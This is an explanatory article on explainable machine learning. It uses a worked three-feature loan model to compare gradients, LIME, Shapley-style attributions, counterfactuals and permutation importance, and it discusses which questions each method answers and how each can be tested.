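# Explaining how a model's outputs depend on its inputs: the questions, the methods that answer them and the tests of correctness

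## What does it mean to explain how a model's outputs depend on its inputs?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from hand-written rules. To build one that tells good borrowers from bad ones, developers run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match a large set of known examples. The resulting model often predicts well but is hard to understand. According to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. Revealing every operation and parameter would explain such a network completely,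 as they point out, but nobody could use that explanation.

Courts have faced the same difficulty. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is information about how the output depends on the input.

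### The model as a function

The model function, f, is the rule that assigns an output to each input of a trained model, regardless of how the model computes it. The input consists of features, such as an applicant's income, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. The output may be a number, a label or a probability.

A small invented case will do for an example. A bank's model looks at three features of a loan applicant, each of them 0 (no) or 1 (yes): whether the applicant has an income (a), savings (b) and a guarantor (c), meaning someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not. The model approves the loan, output 1, if the applicant has an income and also has savings or a guarantor or both. Otherwise the output is 0. As a formula:

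f(a, b, c) = a(b + c − bc)

The bracket equals 1 when at least one of b and c is 1 (subtracting bc keeps it from equaling 2 when both are 1), and multiplying by a makes the output 0 for any applicant without an income. There are only eight possible inputs.

| Income (a) | Savings (b) | Guarantor (c) | Output f(a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
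| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant whose approval needs explaining has all three, so she is in the last row. If she lost her income, the bank would refuse her, so by that test her income mattered. Losing only her savings or only her guarantor would change nothing, because she would still have the other. But the two still mattered, since she would get no loan if she had neither. If she were told that only her income had counted, and then spent her savings and released her guarantor, the bank would refuse her next application.

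One person might reasonably answer that the income was decisive, another that income and savings together were enough, and a third that savings and guarantor deserve equal shares of the credit, but smaller ones than income. All three can see everything about the model in the same eight rows. They disagree because they interpret "mattered" differently, so better access to the model would not settle the question.

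### An explanation as a summary of the function

With eight rows, anyone can read the whole table. With thirty yes-or-no features the table would have more than a billion rows, and for images or text there is no hope of writing it down. An explanation therefore has to be much smaller than f. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give this idea an exact form. They treat an explanation as a map that takes the function f, a probability distribution D over inputs (which says how common each kind of input is) and one particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers:

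(f, D, x) → (e₁, …, e_k)

An explanation can be compared to an ordinary statistic such as the mean, which takes an entire distribution and returns one number. In the loan example, f is the table, x is (1, 1, 1), and D records how often each of the eight kinds of applicant comes to the bank. Some explanations use only some of the terms on the left-hand side.

Many different things fit this definition. One is the derivative of f at x, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Another is an attribution, a list that gives each feature a number for its share in, or influence on, the output. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods that produce attributions. The nearest input to x that receives a different output also fits, since an input is a list of numbers. So would a rule such as "income and savings are enough", once someone has coded which features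 appear in it. The definition is deliberately broad. It also includes a model's error rate, and a summary can fit it without answering any question a person had.

### What a summary of f leaves out

Someone who asks "Why did the bank approve her?" may also be asking about something that the table does not contain. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) distinguishes the system in the world, the dataset drawn from it, the function, the model that computes the function, and the procedure that trained the model. Someone could want any of these explained.

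Two programs can compute the same loan function f by different mechanisms. One might check the income first and stop if there is none, while another might look up the right row in a stored table. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the inside of a neural network, could tell these programs apart, but no summary of f could.

Most explanation methods take the model as fixed, but a prediction also depends on the data the model was trained on. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) traces a prediction back to that data by estimating how the prediction would have differed if the model had been trained without a given example. For the bank, that would mean finding the past loans that led the model to give the guarantor the weight it does.

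*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers who study features, training examples and internal components all use the same few techniques, so you cannot tell from the technique alone which of these someone is studying. For example, one can remove a feature, a training example or a neuron and observe the output each time. The results describe how the output depends on the input, the training data and the model's internal components, respectively.

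An explanation can depend only on the function f that a network computes, even if producing the explanation requires access to the network's parameters. For example, computing a derivative usually involves the parameters, but any other network with the same outputs would have the same derivative. Bordt and colleagues note that some methods for neural networks do depend on how the network is parametrised, so their definition would have to take the parameters in place of f. These methods could give different explanations for two networks that agree on every input.

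Finally, the way a model's outputs depend on its inputs can differ from how things are related in the world. Whether guarantors make repayment more likely is a fact about borrowers, and the bank's model may have it wrong. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated twenty random features and a random target unrelated to any of them, then trained a model on a small sample, which it overfitted. SHAP showed that the model's outputs depended on a number of the features. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when someone shuffles one feature's values among the data points, and by that measure every feature was irrelevant on fresh data. Both results were right, because the model did depend on those features even though they were useless for predicting the target.

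### One output or all of them, and models that need no separate explanation

A local explanation explains one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. "Nobody without an income gets a loan" is global. "Losing her savings would not have changed her result" is local, and it does not hold for every applicant. Someone with an income and savings but no guarantor would be refused the loan if they lost their savings. A global score for savings has to combine such cases into one number, which usually depends on how common each kind of applicant is, and therefore on the distribution D.

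An alternative to explaining a model after training is to train one that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a handful of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for doing this wherever a decision seriously affects someone's life. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool in the US justice system that estimates whether a person will be arrested again. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

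Rudin also objects in principle to explaining a model afterwards. She argues that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Researchers call this second model a surrogate, and they call the closeness of its outputs to the original model's outputs its fidelity. If the fidelity were perfect, the surrogate would equal the original, and the original would be unnecessary. So the surrogate is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

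This seems right about surrogates that stand in for the whole of f, but it does not apply to every kind of summary. For example, "Without her income, and with everything else unchanged, the bank would have refused her" is much simpler than f and exactly true. A mean, likewise, is one small, true fact about a distribution. Rudin proposes calling most so-called explanations "summaries of predictions". Bordt and colleagues reach a similar view, though they are more hopeful about what such summaries can do.

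The two approaches are also less distinct than the dispute suggests. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of linear regression, the standard case of a readable model. To explain one of its predictions, people multiply each feature's value by its coefficient and subtract the average effect, which gives exactly the same result as the Shapley value, a common after-training method. Similarly, the loan model's formula fits on one line but doesn't show which feature mattered. People explaining a readable model don't need to approximate, but they still have to choose which question to answer.

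### Why methods alter the input, and what goes wrong when they do

A single output doesn't show whether or how a model's output depends on its inputs. A bank that approves everybody would also give f(1, 1, 1) = 1. Saying that the approval depended on the income is a claim about the output at another input, (0, 1, 1), and the direct way to check it is to run the model there.

Most methods therefore follow the recipe in *Methods Overview*: sample some data, alter it, run the model on the altered data, and aggregate the outputs. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, does this around one input. It keeps random subsets of the features and drops the rest, runs f on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods that all work by simulating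 the removal of features. These methods differ, among other things, in whether they replace a removed feature with a neutral value, average over many possible values, or use a separate model trained without it. Derivatives belong to the same family because they describe the effect of an infinitely small alteration. Altering inputs and recording outputs is also practical because it requires no knowledge of the model's insides, as *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) stresses.

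Observing a model on ordinary data is a poor substitute for changing its inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate for COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate could use race and match the scores fairly well even if COMPAS did not use race. If COMPAS has a race entry, running it twice on the same record with only that entry changed would show whether it uses race.

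But altered inputs can be unlike anything in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that includes both gender and pregnancy. If the pregnancy column is shuffled to measure its importance, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. This can happen even when features are unrelated. If a method tests incomes at equal steps from the lowest to the highest, and the highest belongs to one billionaire, nearly all of them will be incomes that hardly anybody has.

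Hooker and Mentch used a simulation with a known correct answer to measure how correlation between features distorts permutation importance. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had equal weights, so a sound measure should rank them equally. When all ten features were independent, permutation importance gave the correct order for linear models, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. Hooker and Mentch then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the weights. The order stayed correct for the linear models, but for the forests and networks, permutation importance ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and frequently above a feature whose weight was 20% larger.

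The cause is extrapolation. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no cases where one is high and the other low, but shuffling one of them creates many. For such a case, a decision tree outputs an average over the training points in the same leaf, which may be far away. Changing a feature that has no bearing on the target can then make the output jump.

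The resulting score does reflect something true about the forest, which responds to the irrelevant feature in those empty regions. That response matters to anyone who wants to know what the model would do with unusual inputs. Molnar and colleagues note that extrapolation is a problem for studying behaviour under realistic data but can be the correct choice for studying sensitivity outside it. The score misleads readers who take it to describe how the model treats the cases it normally meets.

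One remedy is to alter features only in ways the data support. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part left over, after a transformation that keeps every value within its observed range. They prove that the altered points follow the same distribution as the originals if the dependence among the features has a particular form (a Gaussian copula), which real data may not have. The restriction also changes the score, which now reflects only the information that a feature carries and the others do not. A feature that the model uses heavily may therefore score low because another one nearly duplicates it.

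The same problem can arise in the loan table. Suppose nobody in the bank's records had savings and a guarantor but no income. The row (0, 1, 1) would then describe no known applicant, yet the claim that the income was decisive rests on that row alone. If somebody wrote the rule down, the row's output of 0 is as good as any other entry, but if a model learned from those records, the 0 would be an extrapolation never tested against any past loan.

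## Which questions about inputs and outputs can an explanation answer?

People could disagree about the loan applicant because "mattered" has several meanings. Researchers have tried to prevent such disagreements by listing the questions people ask about a model and working out which methods answer each one.

### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a question bank for designers of AI products. They started from the methods. They grouped the known ways of explaining a model by what a user would see, such as a ranking of features, a rule or a similar example, and then looked for the questions that each could answer. Four types of question came from earlier work by Lim and Dey, who had collected questions from the public about software that reacts to its user's circumstances: how, why, why not and what if. Liao and colleagues found that existing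 methods could answer two more, which they called "how to be that" and "how to still be this". For the loan applicant, who has an income, savings and a guarantor, the six look like this:

| Type | Question about the loan | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | What rule does the model follow for everybody? | It approves anyone with an income and also savings or a guarantor |
| Why | Why did it approve her? | Open: her income, her income and savings together, or a share for each feature |
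| Why not | Why did it not refuse her? | She has an income, and without one it would have refused her |
| What if | What if she had no savings? | It would still approve her |
| How to be that | What is the least that would have to change for a refusal? | Her income |
| How to still be this | How much could change without a refusal? | She could lose her savings or her guarantor, but not both |

Three further categories cover the training data, the meaning of the output and the model's performance. To find out what these nine categories missed, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who listed the questions that users of their products had and then went through the categories. The bank covered 124 of the 170 user questions they collected. Another 22 had no general bearing on AI products ("what is the summary of the article?"). The remaining 24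 went into a new category, with questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what happened to other users. The coverage is good, but the questions came from practitioners at one company rather than directly from users.

The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" highest. One who worked on a sales tool complained that LIME would attribute a garment's poor prospects to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do better. The designers ranked "what if" and the two "how to" questions lower and could recall only three user questions of that kind, though Liao and colleagues suspect that people rarely ask for features they haven't seen in a product.

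People often ask "why", but the question does little to narrow the choice of method. Liao and colleagues list nine kinds of method, and by their mapping seven can answer "why", at least in some cases. Someone who asks only why the bank approved a loan could therefore receive a decision tree, a feature ranking, a rule or the file of a similar past applicant. Newer systems have the same problem. *SimXAI* (2026) describes a program that lets people question a model in conversation. The program has eleven functions based on the question bank, of which one returns the prediction and ten answer explanatory questions. A language model chooses the function, but whoever wrote the functions has already decided which kind of explanation a "why" question receives.

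### Who is asking, and what would count as success

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) sorts questions by who needs the answers. It uses the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr studied information-processing systems. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware it does it. Zednik applies these levels to a loan risk model. The clerk who enters an applicant's data needs to know what the system does, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. Developers who repair the system need to know how it works and occasionally where. The applicant, the officer who makes the decision and the regulator need to know why the system does what it does.

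Zednik uses "why" in an unusual sense. In this account, f itself answers the what-question, and answering the why-question means showing that f matches some regularity in the world, such as a link between income and repayment. The eight rows of the loan table would then completely answer the what-question, but since they contain no information about who repaid, they would not answer any part of the why-question.

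Zednik thinks that a heatmap, which highlights the pixels most responsible for a classification, can sometimes answer both kinds of question. If the bright pixels look like a handwritten 2, the model gave the output "2" because the image depicts a 2. If a classifier of friendly and enemy tanks relies on pixels that look like clouds, it has learned to classify the weather (Zednik notes that the tank story is probably apocryphal). But a correct heatmap shows only which pixels the output depended on, and the viewer has to recognise the digit or cloud in them. Zednik concedes that the technique is of little use when the highlighted features resemble nothing that people can name. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats explainable AI as a causal problem, separates questions about the model from questions about the world. It classes "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about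 the world, and a rejected applicant's question about how to get a different result as a question about a decision.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by how one should judge them, which depends on what someone wants to change.

- A diagnostic explanation identifies what led a trained model to a particular output, so that someone can change that output.
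- An expectation explanation supports general predictions about a model, for example because its architecture only adds up the separate effects of the features.
- An explication explanation succeeds if the person who receives it understands it.
- A role explanation justifies using the model in its social position at all. Learning that a prescription came from a qualified doctor is an explanation of this kind, and it leaves open whether the doctor chose the right drug.

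This scheme usefully separates whether an explanation is true from whether people understand it. An explanation can be clear to the applicant but wrong about the model, so testing one property doesn't test the other. However, Yao puts heatmaps, LIME and Shapley values together under "diagnostic", so the scheme can't help anyone choose among them. Yao would rather call such methods diagnostics than explanations, and compares them to a flight recorder, whose data are only the start of a crash investigation.

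### The spam-filter argument

All these schemes assume that explanation methods can answer many questions. One philosophical argument concludes that they answer only one. It imagines a curious user, Alice, whose spam filter has just marked an email as spam. She might reasonably ask seven things:

1. Why did the filter classify this email as spam?
2. How does the filter distinguish spam from other mail?
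3. What distinguishes the emails labelled as spam in the training data from the rest?
4. How does the filter work?
5. Does it work like the filter she used before?
6. Why does it disagree with her about this email?
7. What distinguishes spam from normal email, as a universal rule?

The argument then eliminates six of these questions. The question about a universal rule concerns what spam is, whereas explanation methods deal with models. Why the filter classified this email as it did and how the filter works both depend on the training data, the type of model and the developers' other choices, but someone can compute a feature attribution without knowing any of these. The comparisons with the old filter and with Alice's own opinion have trivial answers, because two complex models hardly ever compute the same function and no complex model decides as Alice does. One could find what separates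 the labelled emails by training simple models on them, as people did long before explainable AI existed. One could also train a complex model and then simplify it, but that amounts to asking how the filter distinguishes spam, which is the only question left. Its general form is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand.

One of the two tasks in answering this question is *approximation*, which means finding a surrogate with high fidelity. Simpler surrogates generally have lower fidelity, so someone has to decide how much fidelity to give up for simplicity. There is also no agreed measure of simplicity. Possible measures include the number of steps in a computation and, for a decision tree, the length of its longest path.

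*Translation* means connecting the attributes that the model uses to attributes that people have words for. If the filter uses a single bit that equals 1 whenever an email contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If it uses a number computed from the whole text that happens to rise when "money" appears, somebody has to discover the connection. The number may also not correspond to anything people have a name for. Translation also depends on the audience, because a sender's IP address is meaningful to a mail administrator but not to most recipients.

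Explaining an image classifier requires both translation and approximation. Any simple function from raw pixels to the label "cat" will be inaccurate, because much of the classifier's work is finding shapes and objects in the pixels. A person who already thinks in terms of ears and whiskers doesn't need that part explained. It would be better to translate the pixels into such features first and then approximate how the label depends on them, but combining the two steps is still an open problem.

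The argument is right that user questions need translation, which lists of such questions tend to take for granted. Its elimination of the first question is less convincing. "Why did the filter classify this email as spam?" may be a request for the filter's history, but Alice may also want to know what in the email made the difference. A method can tell her, for example, that the filter lets the email through if two particular words are deleted. This reading appears at the start of the argument, which later counts such answers as local approximations of the model. But they are exact, and anyone can check them by running the filter on the shortened email. The question about her old filter is also less trivial than it looks, since Alice may want to know where the two filters differ rather than whether they do.

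The loan model is a counterexample to the spam-filter argument. It is already a simple function of attributes that everybody understands, so it needs no approximation or translation, and the argument implies that an explanation method has no question left to answer. But people who have the whole formula can still disagree about why the bank approved this applicant.

### The demand for an interpretation

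Bordt and colleagues set a different test. They hold that any short summary of f has the form of an explanation, but that people can rely on it only if it has an interpretation, meaning that it makes an intuitive concept exact and the link between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove such a link, because the intuitive concept has no formal definition, but there are good ways to argue for one. One is what Bordt and colleagues call a convergence argument. In the 1930s, for example, logicians proposed several definitions of a computable function that looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, which is evidence that they had captured the intuitive idea. Another is an argument by derivation, in which one lists the properties that any acceptable definition must have and proves that only one candidate has them all.

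Counterfactual explanations answer a precise question, which is what would need to change to get a different prediction. Anchors also answer a precise question, which is what rule, such as a condition on income and savings, almost always keeps the output the same. Both kinds of explanation make clear which inputs they apply to. A counterfactual for one applicant, for example, need not hold for another.

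Bordt and colleagues argue that attribution methods cannot all be formal versions of the same concept. The methods are all supposed to show which features were important, but they give very different numbers for the same prediction. Users then supply their own meanings. They take an attribution of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant or, for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, that the model is fair. Neither conclusion follows. Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can settle what attributions mean, just as a contest between the mean and the median could not establish which is the better summary of incomes.

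That comparison also shows where the divergence argument goes too far. The mean and the median of the same incomes differ, yet both have a clear meaning. Divergence proves that attribution methods do not all share one concept, but each might still have its own. If we delete one feature at a time from the loan applicant's record and score each by the drop in the output, income scores 1, and savings and guarantor score 0. If we instead start with someone who has none of the three, add one feature at a time and score each by the rise, all three score 0. Both lists are correct. The first shows how far the applicant's output would fall if she lost one feature, and the second shows how far the output would rise if a person with none gained one. They conflict only if someone presents both as the importance of the features. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) makes a similar allowance by requiring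 agreement only among methods with the same goal before an explanation counts as robust, so it would not compare a global SHAP explanation with a local LIME one.

Counterfactuals do not pass as easily as Bordt and colleagues suggest. The bank would refuse the applicant if she lost her income, and also if she lost both her savings and her guarantor. Losing her income is the smaller change if we count changed features, but someone who considered losing a job far worse than losing savings and a guarantor would choose the other. Counterfactual methods can therefore also give different answers. Their advantage is that a single run of the model shows whether the proposed change alters the output. An attribution of 0.3 usually doesn't correspond to any single run, and its meaning depends entirely on the rule that produced it. An attribution method can still be interpreted if its developers state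 that rule and the question it answers, as Bordt and colleagues also recommend.

Readers are unlikely to work out for themselves which questions an explanation answers. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how one applicant's score would change with each feature. They generally understood what each display showed, but when they needed information it did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For instance, they inferred a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. More explanations did not reliably correct them, even when a chatbot matched each of their questions to a suitable method, as question-bank systems do. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first explains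 why the user's inference is unsupported and then offers the right kind of explanation. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognise what an explanation leaves unanswered.

### Is knowing the inputs and outputs enough?

A more basic objection is that a method may answer its question correctly and still explain nothing. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez distinguishes understanding how a model works from functional understanding, which covers only the model's purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs. Páez argues that settling for functional understanding means trusting the model "as one trusts a reliable oracle" and largely giving up on explaining why it does what it does.

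Páez gives three reasons. A model that was reliable on past data may have learned patterns that will not hold in future data. Functional explanations tend to suit what users want to hear, which makes them too simple. And if a model's decision does harm, nobody can assign blame from its past accuracy alone. Páez adds that changing inputs and watching the outputs produces generalisations from a few trials, not true counterfactual reasoning. Someone who understands the atmosphere, by contrast, can work out what would happen to global temperatures if all human activity stopped.

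*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses a case from medicine to show why this worry is serious. The naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons worked against scurvy, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration for all sailors. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy kept failing for no apparent reason. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper tubes, or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The failures made sense only once scientists had identified vitamin C.

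Páez's reasons count less against functional understanding than they seem to. The worries about future data and blame are objections to relying on a record of past accuracy, but someone who knows how the outputs depend on the inputs knows much more than that record. If changing only the birthplace on an application turns an approval into a refusal, a regulator has strong evidence of discrimination without looking inside the model. Oversimplification is a danger for every kind of explanation, including the surrogate models that Páez recommends. People usually fit surrogates to the original model's inputs and outputs, so surrogates rest on the same sort of evidence as the trials that Páez finds too weak.

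*Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) argues for functional answers. A model is a mathematical object that many different computers can run, and strictly speaking only the computers have causes and effects. An output is explained by a pattern of counterfactual dependence, that is, by what the output would have been if the input had been different. Working this out for the climate takes theory, but one can usually just run a model on the other input, and the result is what the function gives as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

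Boge and Mosig likewise separate what a model has learned from how it works. They describe particle physicists who explicitly added certain physical quantities to a network's data, which hardly improved its performance. When the physicists removed the information about those quantities from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently extracted the quantities from the data by itself, and the physicists could establish this without knowing how it had done so.

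Páez is still right that each run of a model shows its output for only one input. A trial of boiled lemon juice could have exposed the navy's mistake without any chemistry, but somebody would first have had to suspect that boiling mattered. Knowing a mechanism helps people see which untested cases to worry about, which past runs often don't.

### Four goals

Questions about how outputs depend on inputs reduce to four goals. The answer to "what if" describes how the output responds when the inputs vary. The answer to "how to be that", and usually to "why not", gives the change needed to get a different output. The answer to "how to still be this" identifies features that are sufficient for the current output, so the others can change without affecting it. "Why" can have any of the four goals, but the usual answer is the fourth, a list of how much each feature contributes. "How" covers the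 same goals for all inputs instead of one.

The eight rows of the loan table determine the response, the sufficient features and the change needed for the loan applicant. Her income's contribution, however, is undefined until someone chooses a baseline (the reference applicant or applicants to compare her with) and a value function (the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are treated as known).

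Boge and Mosig argue that the explanations people draw from these methods should be testable, as scientific explanations are. The last column of the table therefore states what would make each kind of answer false. In that column, x is the input whose output needs explaining and x′ is another input. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values alone fix the output, and a contrastive reason is a set of features for which some change in values changes the output.

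| Goal | Question in plain words | Formal object | Method families | What would make an answer false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to variation | How does the output change when this feature changes? | The values of f as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, or the derivative of f at x | Derivatives, response curves and averages of such curves | The model's output at a changed input, or its rate of change at x, differs from the one stated |
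| Contribution | How much did each feature add to or take from the output? | One number per feature, computed from f and x with a stated baseline and value function | Shapley values, LIME, attributions based on derivatives | The numbers differ from those that the stated rule gives for this model and baseline |
| Sufficiency | Which features were enough for this output? | A set S of features such that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S | Sufficient reasons; anchors, which allow a small share of exceptions | Some x′ agrees with x on S but receives a different output (for anchors, too many do) |
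| Change needed | What would have to be different for another output? | An x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), as close to x as possible by a stated measure of distance | Counterfactual explanations, contrastive reasons | x′ receives the same output as x, or a closer input already receives a different one |

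## How does the output change as the inputs vary?

Methods that describe how f responds to its inputs differ mainly in how far they move from the original input. The gradient describes infinitely small changes, LIME covers a neighbourhood, and partial dependence follows a feature through its whole range. For the loan applicant's savings, the correct values are 0 for the gradient, about 0.22 for LIME (with one reasonable setting) and 0.25 for partial dependence.

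### The gradient

The gradient of f at an input x is the list of its partial derivatives there, one for each feature:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. Finding it for a neural network takes little computation, because a single backward pass gives every entry, even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

For the loan model, f(a, b, c) = a(b + c − bc), the three derivatives are:

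∂f/∂a = b + c − bc

∂f/∂b = a(1 − c)

∂f/∂c = a(1 − b)

For the applicant, who has an income, savings and a guarantor, the gradient is (1, 0, 0). The entry for savings contains the factor 1 − c, which is zero because she has a guarantor.

A yes-or-no feature can't change slightly, so it is not obvious what these derivatives mean. This formula is linear in each feature separately, so each derivative equals the change in the output when that feature goes from 0 to 1. Another formula for the same decisions might not have this property. For example, replacing a with a² leaves all eight outputs unchanged but doubles the derivative for income to 2. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) therefore rules out gradient-based methods for yes-or-no inputs.

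Gradients can also mislead when the inputs are continuous. A decision tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, however much the tree depends on its features. A neural network's gradient may differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that common local explanations are uninformative unless one assumes something about how smooth or simple the model is.

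### LIME

LIME uses larger changes than the gradient does. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes the method as a search for the best surrogate g in a family G of readable models:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here L measures how badly g imitates f near x, π_x fixes how much each altered input counts, and Ω measures how complex g is. In its usual form, the method has five steps:

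1. Describe the input in components that people can read, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. The model itself may work with quite different features.
2. Make altered copies by switching off random components, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run f on every copy.
4. Give each copy z the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
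5. Select at most K components with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model to them by minimising the weighted squared error, Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one test, a classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on new data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

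The loan applicant has only eight altered copies (counting the original), so there is no need to sample. Suppose that each feature she loses halves a copy's weight, which is what the formula gives for ordinary distance and a suitable σ. The best linear fit is then:

g(a, b, c) = −8/27 + (8/9)a + (2/9)b + (2/9)c

Income scores 0.89, and savings and guarantor each score 0.22. Savings now have a nonzero score because some of the copies have no guarantor. In a narrower neighbourhood those copies would weigh less, and the scores would approach the gradient, (1, 0, 0). If all eight copies weighed the same, the scores would be 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. How much savings seem to matter therefore depends on σ, and nothing about the applicant or the bank determines which σ to use.

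For the applicant herself, g gives 28/27, or about 1.04, whereas f gives 1, so the surrogate is slightly wrong about the output it should explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME makes this error systematically. Their method forces g and f to agree at x. They also distinguish two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average disagreement between g and f over the neighbourhood. Relevance error measures how far f's outputs differ from f(x), counting only the inputs to which g gives the same value as it gives x.

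Relevance error is closer to what a user wants to know, but minimising it is intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues prove that a small fidelity error limits the relevance error. If each changed feature multiplies an input's weight by r, the relevance error of an explanation with k features that agrees with f at x is at most (1 + r)^k times its fidelity error. In their experiments, their explanations consistently had lower relevance error than LIME's, although LIME's sometimes had lower fidelity error.

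### One framework for many local methods

LIME and the gradient look like different kinds of method, but Han and colleagues show that both are cases of local function approximation. An explanation of this kind is the model g* that best imitates f under random changes ξ to the input:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution Z

Z defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how much g and f disagree. Eight popular methods fit this description. All use linear models for G and differ only in neighbourhood and loss. Two of them, KernelSHAP (a way of computing SHAP values) and Integrated Gradients, serve mainly to divide an output among the features.

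| Method | Change to the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add noise, in the limit of none | The gradient of f |
| SmoothGrad | Add noise | The gradient of f |
| C-LIME | Add noise | The output of f |
| LIME | Switch features off, with most weight on small changes | The output of f |
| KernelSHAP | Switch features off, with weights from Shapley's theory | The output of f |
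| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | The output of f |
| Gradient × Input | Multiply the whole input by a number just below 1 | The gradient of f |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | The gradient of f |

A "no free lunch" theorem follows. Let d(f, G) be the largest error that the best model in G makes on any input. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This is because the explanation is itself a member of G, so it has an error of at least d(f, G) on some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

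In the loan model, for example, the linear function that matches the applicant's output and gradient is g = a. It gives the model's exact output for her and for everyone who differs from her in only one feature, but not for someone with an income and nothing else, who differs from her in two.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, since an error far from the input being explained doesn't matter to someone who only cares about small changes. But it does mean that nobody can call an explanation the best without specifying a neighbourhood, and that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the neighbourhood among five choices that studies should report but often leave implicit.

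To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose a sanity check that tests whether the explanation recovers f when f is linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a feature with weight 2 and value 3 scores 6. That is a failure only if the question was how the output responds to a change, because 6 is the correct amount the feature adds compared with a value of zero.

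Their other, more serious objection to switching a feature off is that this compares only two of its values. If the output follows a sine wave and is the same at both values, the feature scores zero even though the output varies a great deal between them.

### Fidelity depends on where one measures it

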